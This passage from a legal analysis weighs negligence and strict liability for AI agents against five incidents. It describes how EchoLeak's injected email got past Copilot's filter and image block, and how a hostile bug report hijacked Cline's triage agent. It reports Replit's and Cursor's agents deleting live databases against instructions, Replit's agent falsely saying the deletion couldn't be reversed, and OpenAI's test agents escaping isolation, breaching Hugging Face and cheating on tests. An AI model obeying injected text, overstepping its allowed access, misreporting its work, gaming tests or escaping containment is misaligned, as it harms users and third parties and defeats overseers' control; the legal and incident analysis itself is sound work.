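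A contract between the wholesaler and its vendor doesn't bind a supplier who never agreed to it. Where the law allows, that supplier can sue the wholesaler for its full loss, and the contract's liability cap prevents the wholesaler from recovering most of that amount from the vendor. Before signing, the wholesaler should therefore compare the cap with the value of what the agent can access.

### Whether negligence is the right test

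*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) is mainly about the companies that develop powerful models. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits general-purpose AI because it is flexible and takes account of benefits to people who never pay the developer. But he wants courts to change negligence law to allow claims for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. He also wants them to let a jury hear some cases without further proof of carelessness, if the model's behaviour resembles a crime or clearly falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect.

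Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise prefers limited changes over a new system. He compares the difficulty of proving that an AI caused harm to the difficulty of proving causation in medical cases, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Courts found ways to handle those claims, and he expects them to find ways to handle AI claims too.

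Other scholars prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who would treat some AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, and Gabriel Weil, who combines strict liability with punitive damages. Hawthorne warns in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence law may leave outsiders without compensation if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm them. Some members of IMDA's group also favoured strict liability because it spares victims a technical dispute about whose component failed. Others worried that it would treat companies that invested in safeguards the same as those that didn't.

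That last worry seems overstated for the wholesaler. A company that had to pay for every theft would still spend $7,200 on calls to avoid an average of $22,500 in losses, and would still refuse to spend $144,000 to avoid $2,500. Strict liability would mainly change who bears the remaining $2,500 a year, and victims would no longer have to prove which precaution was missing. It might also persuade a company to stop using an agent for payments if the savings didn't cover the remaining risk, which negligence law is less able to do. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where careful companies would still cause a lot of harm to people who gain nothing from the agent, and an invoice agent whose bank changes all go through a clerk is not a good example of that.

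Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard based on how the system was built. The agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. It would also have to show how certain its advice is, check during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wants, and keep records that reveal tampering. A user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode could bear more of the fault, but that choice would not excuse a design that set no limits on what the agent could do. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also treat an AI's safety features as evidence of how much care the people behind it took.

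These proposals would give courts something concrete to examine. But a company could easily satisfy the first requirement with a confirmation prompt that most people approve without reading. A court would still have to decide the ordinary negligence question of whether the control was good enough for the risk.

Even a change to product liability might not avoid this kind of balancing. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains that, since an influential 1998 restatement of American law, design defect claims have largely depended on weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. If the economic loss rule didn't bar its claim, a wholesaler suing its vendor over a badly designed agent could spend much of the trial arguing about what a safer design would have cost.

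## Real incidents judged against the standard

In four of the five incidents below, someone skipped an ordinary precaution that would have taken a few hours to a few weeks. A court could fairly easily call that careless. The victims would have a harder time winning damages, because most of them got their data back, lost only money, or had accepted contracts that limit their claims.

### EchoLeak: a flaw that customers couldn't fix

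Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending an employee one email. They published the flaw in June, after Microsoft had fixed it, and called it EchoLeak.

The employee didn't have to click anything. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents, and the email's text made Copilot put internal information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions and a block on images from unknown sites. The researchers got past the filter by wording the instructions as though they were for the employee, and past the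 block by going through a Microsoft service that the block allowed.

The danger was known by August 2024, when the researcher Johann Rehberger published another way of getting data out of Copilot with a hostile email. But only Microsoft could close this gap, and it did so on its own servers. Customers could only control what Copilot could search. Many companies leave old folders open to all staff, and Copilot may find a salary list there that no employee would have come across. Restricting those permissions might take a mid-sized company a few weeks, and would reduce what an attacker could steal without stopping the attack.

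Microsoft said that no customer had been affected, so nobody has a loss to claim for. If thieves had found the flaw first, a customer sued for negligence could have argued that it could neither see the flaw nor fix it. That argument would be weaker if the customer had left its payroll open to everyone.

### Cline: an agent that read strangers' bug reports

Cline is a free AI coding agent. In December 2025, the company behind it set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on its GitHub page. Sorting reports mostly means reading them and adding labels, but this agent could also run commands.

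The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a hostile report could make the agent run an attacker's commands. The job that ran the agent shared temporary storage with the job that publishes new versions of Cline, so an attacker could get from one to the other and steal the publishing credentials. Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline then quickly removed the agent and began replacing its credentials, but it cancelled the wrong publishing token. On 17 February, somebody used the token that still worked to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. The release stayed up for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads.

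Meta had already published its Rule of Two, and an agent that reads strangers' text, can reach valuable credentials and can run commands has all three properties the rule lists. Removing the command tool would have taken an afternoon and blocked this route. After 9 February, trying the exposed token once would have shown that it still worked. The wholesaler's shutdown plan includes that check for the same reason.

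Carelessness would be easier to prove here than in any of the other cases, particularly for the weeks after Khan's report. It would be harder to prove a loss worth suing over. The altered release seems only to have installed OpenClaw, which is a legitimate program. If each download took up half an hour of a developer's time at $60 an hour, the total loss would be $120,000, but each developer would have lost only $30. Cline's open-source licence also disclaims most liability. The attacker could have used the same token to spread ransomware, and the same mistakes would then have supported much larger claims.

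### Replit: an instruction that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent also wrongly reported that the deletion couldn't be reversed. Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature.

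Replit had let the agent work directly on the live database. Software companies have kept development and live databases separate for decades, and that separation would have limited the deletion to test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company began separating the two databases automatically. As in *Patco*, a court might take the speed of the fix as a sign that it would have been feasible earlier.

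Lemkin's instruction was a weak precaution because nothing outside the model enforced it. A professional software company would struggle to defend relying on such an instruction, but a customer trying out a product sold to people who can't program has a better excuse. Lemkin lost some days of work and Masad offered him a refund, so there was little to sue for.

The publicity probably mattered more legally than the loss, because after newspapers covered the story, a software company could not easily claim it had never imagined an agent deleting live data against instructions.

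### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses" without it. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

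The agent hit a login problem while working in a test environment. According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), an unrelated file contained a token for Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent found this token and, with it, deleted the volume where PocketOS stored its live data. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

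The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but as Brinsa points out, it never exceeded the access it had. When Crane asked for an explanation, it produced a written "confession" listing the rules it had violated. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleled our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details, since the chatbot supplied some of them. The confession isn't needed to establish the deletion, but any account of why the agent did it partly relies on it. A court should give the confession little weight on that question, just as Lemkin would have been wrong to give up on his data because the agent said it was gone.

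PocketOS did not take two precautions. It could have kept the token out of any file the agent could read, which takes minutes once somebody knows the token is there, and it could have kept a recent backup with another provider. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the newest backup that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old. Suppose a nightly copy with another provider costs $600 a year and would avoid $30,000 of losses from an incident like this one. With those invented figures, the copy is worth having if the yearly chance of such an incident is above 2 per cent. PocketOS would have had reason to keep one even without an AI agent, because an employee could also delete the wrong volume.

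### The dispute over Railway's part

Crane blamed Railway as well as Cursor. He said PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it if anyone had known it could also delete live data. The gu-log article lists the other complaints: Railway did not ask for confirmation, did not limit the token to one environment, and kept a volume's backups inside the same volume.

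Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the customer's AI had held a token with full permissions and called an old part of Railway's interface. Newer parts delayed a deletion so that a customer could cancel it, but this one did not. Railway has since added the delay there.

The complaint about the token is probably Crane's strongest. A customer who creates a token while managing domains has little reason to expect that it can delete databases, and the provider can easily warn them on the screen. The complaint about backups is weaker because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The warning was only one sentence, but a company whose customers depend on its data ought to have read that page. A confirmation request also offers less protection against an agent, which can often confirm as easily as it can delete. A delay would have been the better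 safeguard because it gives people time to notice, and Railway already had one elsewhere.

A court could reasonably find both companies careless. Cursor's liability is less clear. Its agent ignored written rules, but developers warn that models sometimes do this. PocketOS would have to show that Cursor had promised that its agent would follow rules more reliably, or that Cursor could have built a safer product at reasonable cost.

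### PocketOS's loss and its customers' loss

PocketOS lost staff time and probably some goodwill. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that restoring the business took 30 hours. Railway helped restore the data, which The Verge says was eventually recovered. That removes what would have been the largest part of any claim. To recover its remaining losses, PocketOS would first have to overcome the terms of its contracts with Railway and Cursor. A court could then reduce the award because PocketOS had left the token where the agent could reach it and had no recent backup of its own.

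The rental companies did nothing careless. They had not chosen the agent, stored the token or decided where the backups went, but for a time they had to run their businesses with months of records missing. Their most obvious claim is against PocketOS, under their contracts. If they sued for negligence, they would have a good argument that PocketOS failed to take reasonable care, because it knew how much they depended on the data and could have kept another copy cheaply. But their losses were financial, so in many states the economic loss rule would limit them to what the contract allows. If that contract limits PocketOS's liability to a few months' fees, a firm that turned away a weekend's customers might recover only part of what it lost.

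A driver who arrived to collect a car and found no booking would claim against the rental company, because the driver's contract is with that company. The rental company could then try to recover any refund it paid from PocketOS. No report of the incident mentions a lawsuit over any of these claims.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the most serious of the five incidents. In July 2026 it was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

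OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No outsider had redirected the agents, which were trying to pass a test. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

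The company had several chances to stop the tests.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The people who later led the response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to the security test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
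| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff took the service offline, withdrew its credentials and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | | The tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests, and on 20 July connected their agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

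OpenAI should have kept the tests off after 5 July until the agents had no connection to any service that could reach the internet. It did roughly that after 20 July, when it blocked outgoing network access and removed the package service from the agents' environment. Doing so two weeks earlier would have delayed some research, which matters to a company competing to release models, but it would almost certainly have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from tests that OpenAI had restarted.

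The July escape was a foreseeable kind of event, even if its exact method was not, because by 7 July agents had already reached the internet through the same service and taken control of it. OpenAI's best defence is that it had blocked every route it knew of and the agents then found a flaw nobody had known about, which would be persuasive if this had been the first escape. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The advice on 27 June is the hardest decision to defend, because it came after a tool had worked as intended and a person had looked at the result.

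In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to the idea that the AI had gone rogue, because people had decided to switch the safeguards off. He is right that the responsibility lies with people. But testing for dangerous abilities may require switching some safeguards off, so the decision was careless only if the test was too poorly isolated to make up for the missing safeguards.

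The records are also incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' activity logs. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI models to read the rest. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt said those models often missed key details or got them wrong. A claimant's experts would have the same amount of text to review.

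### The two California lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself has not sued, as far as reports of the litigation show. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants rely on breaches of other laws. LASST alleges a breach of the state's computer crime statute. It wants court orders and its legal fees, but no damages. An OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

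The complaint relies on the California section that removed the defence that an AI acted autonomously, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. The case may be an early test of the section's effect. The computer crime statute applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, or causes others to. To meet that requirement, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that agents are misbehaving is not obviously the same as knowingly entering Hugging Face's servers. The California section removes a defence, but it contains nothing that treats what an agent "knew" as the company's knowledge.

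LASST also has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and others about the incident. That may qualify, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a possible basis for this kind of claim, in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

California followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which broadly means interfering with rights that a community shares. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents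 during testing, but had made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can also count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. The orders to change how OpenAI tests its models and to give up profits probably matter more to both sides.

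Neither suit has produced a reported ruling. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) found no sign as of 17 November that OpenAI had answered the state's complaint in court. As reported, neither suit includes a negligence claim, so even a complete victory for the claimants would not settle what reasonable care requires.

Hugging Face could bring that claim, and OpenAI's own report would give it strong evidence of breach. Its main obstacle would be that California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial harm between parties with no special relationship, and most of Hugging Face's costs were probably for investigating and repairing its systems. OpenAI would also argue that flaws in Hugging Face's software had let the agents in. The computer crime statute might suit Hugging Face better, because it lets the owner of a system recover the cost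 of checking it for damage, but Hugging Face would still face the same argument about the word "knowingly".

### Claims against companies that only deployed an agent

As of early December 2026, no widely reported ruling, settlement or lawsuit involves a claim that a company was negligent merely for deploying an agent that had too much access or that an injection redirected. Someone may have filed such a claim without attracting attention, and companies often settle these disputes confidentially. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* comes close because the airline was held liable for negligence over a chatbot it deployed, but that case was about wrong information. The Hugging Face suits concern a company that built the models it was running. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic also describes liability for autonomous AI as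 an open legal question.

The incidents suggest that such negligence claims are rare because the company that deploys an agent often suffers most of the damage itself, as PocketOS did, and its customers can usually rely on a contract instead. The first such case is perhaps more likely to follow a leak of personal data than a stolen payment, because a leak can harm thousands of people who never chose to deal with the agent, and courts such as Pennsylvania's have already allowed employees to sue over one.

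### The five incidents compared

| Incident | Missing control and its rough cost | Was the danger known? | Would it have prevented the harm? | Who lost | Would a negligence claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | A complete block on leaks through images, which only Microsoft could build; customers could restrict what Copilot searched, in a few weeks | Yes, from similar attacks in 2024 | Microsoft's fix would have; customers could only have limited a theft | Nobody, according to Microsoft | No, because there was no loss |
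| Cline, 2026 | No command tool for an agent that reads public reports; an afternoon | Yes, and Khan warned Cline directly | Yes | Developers who had to remove an unwanted program | Breach is likely, but the losses are tiny and the licence disclaims most liability |
| Replit, 2025 | Separate development and live databases; days of work for Replit | Yes, as ordinary software practice | Yes | Lemkin, briefly | Not worth bringing |
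| PocketOS, 2026 | No live token within the agent's reach, and a separate backup; hours, plus a small monthly fee | Yes, after Replit, though PocketOS says it didn't know what the token could do | The first would have stopped this deletion; the second would have limited the loss to about a day's data | PocketOS and the rental companies | Customers could probably show breach, but contracts and the economic loss rule limit recovery |
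| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Keeping the tests off until the agents were properly isolated; weeks of delayed research | Yes, from OpenAI's own alerts | Almost certainly | Hugging Face and some of its users | Strong on breach, uncertain on financial loss; nobody is reported to have brought one |
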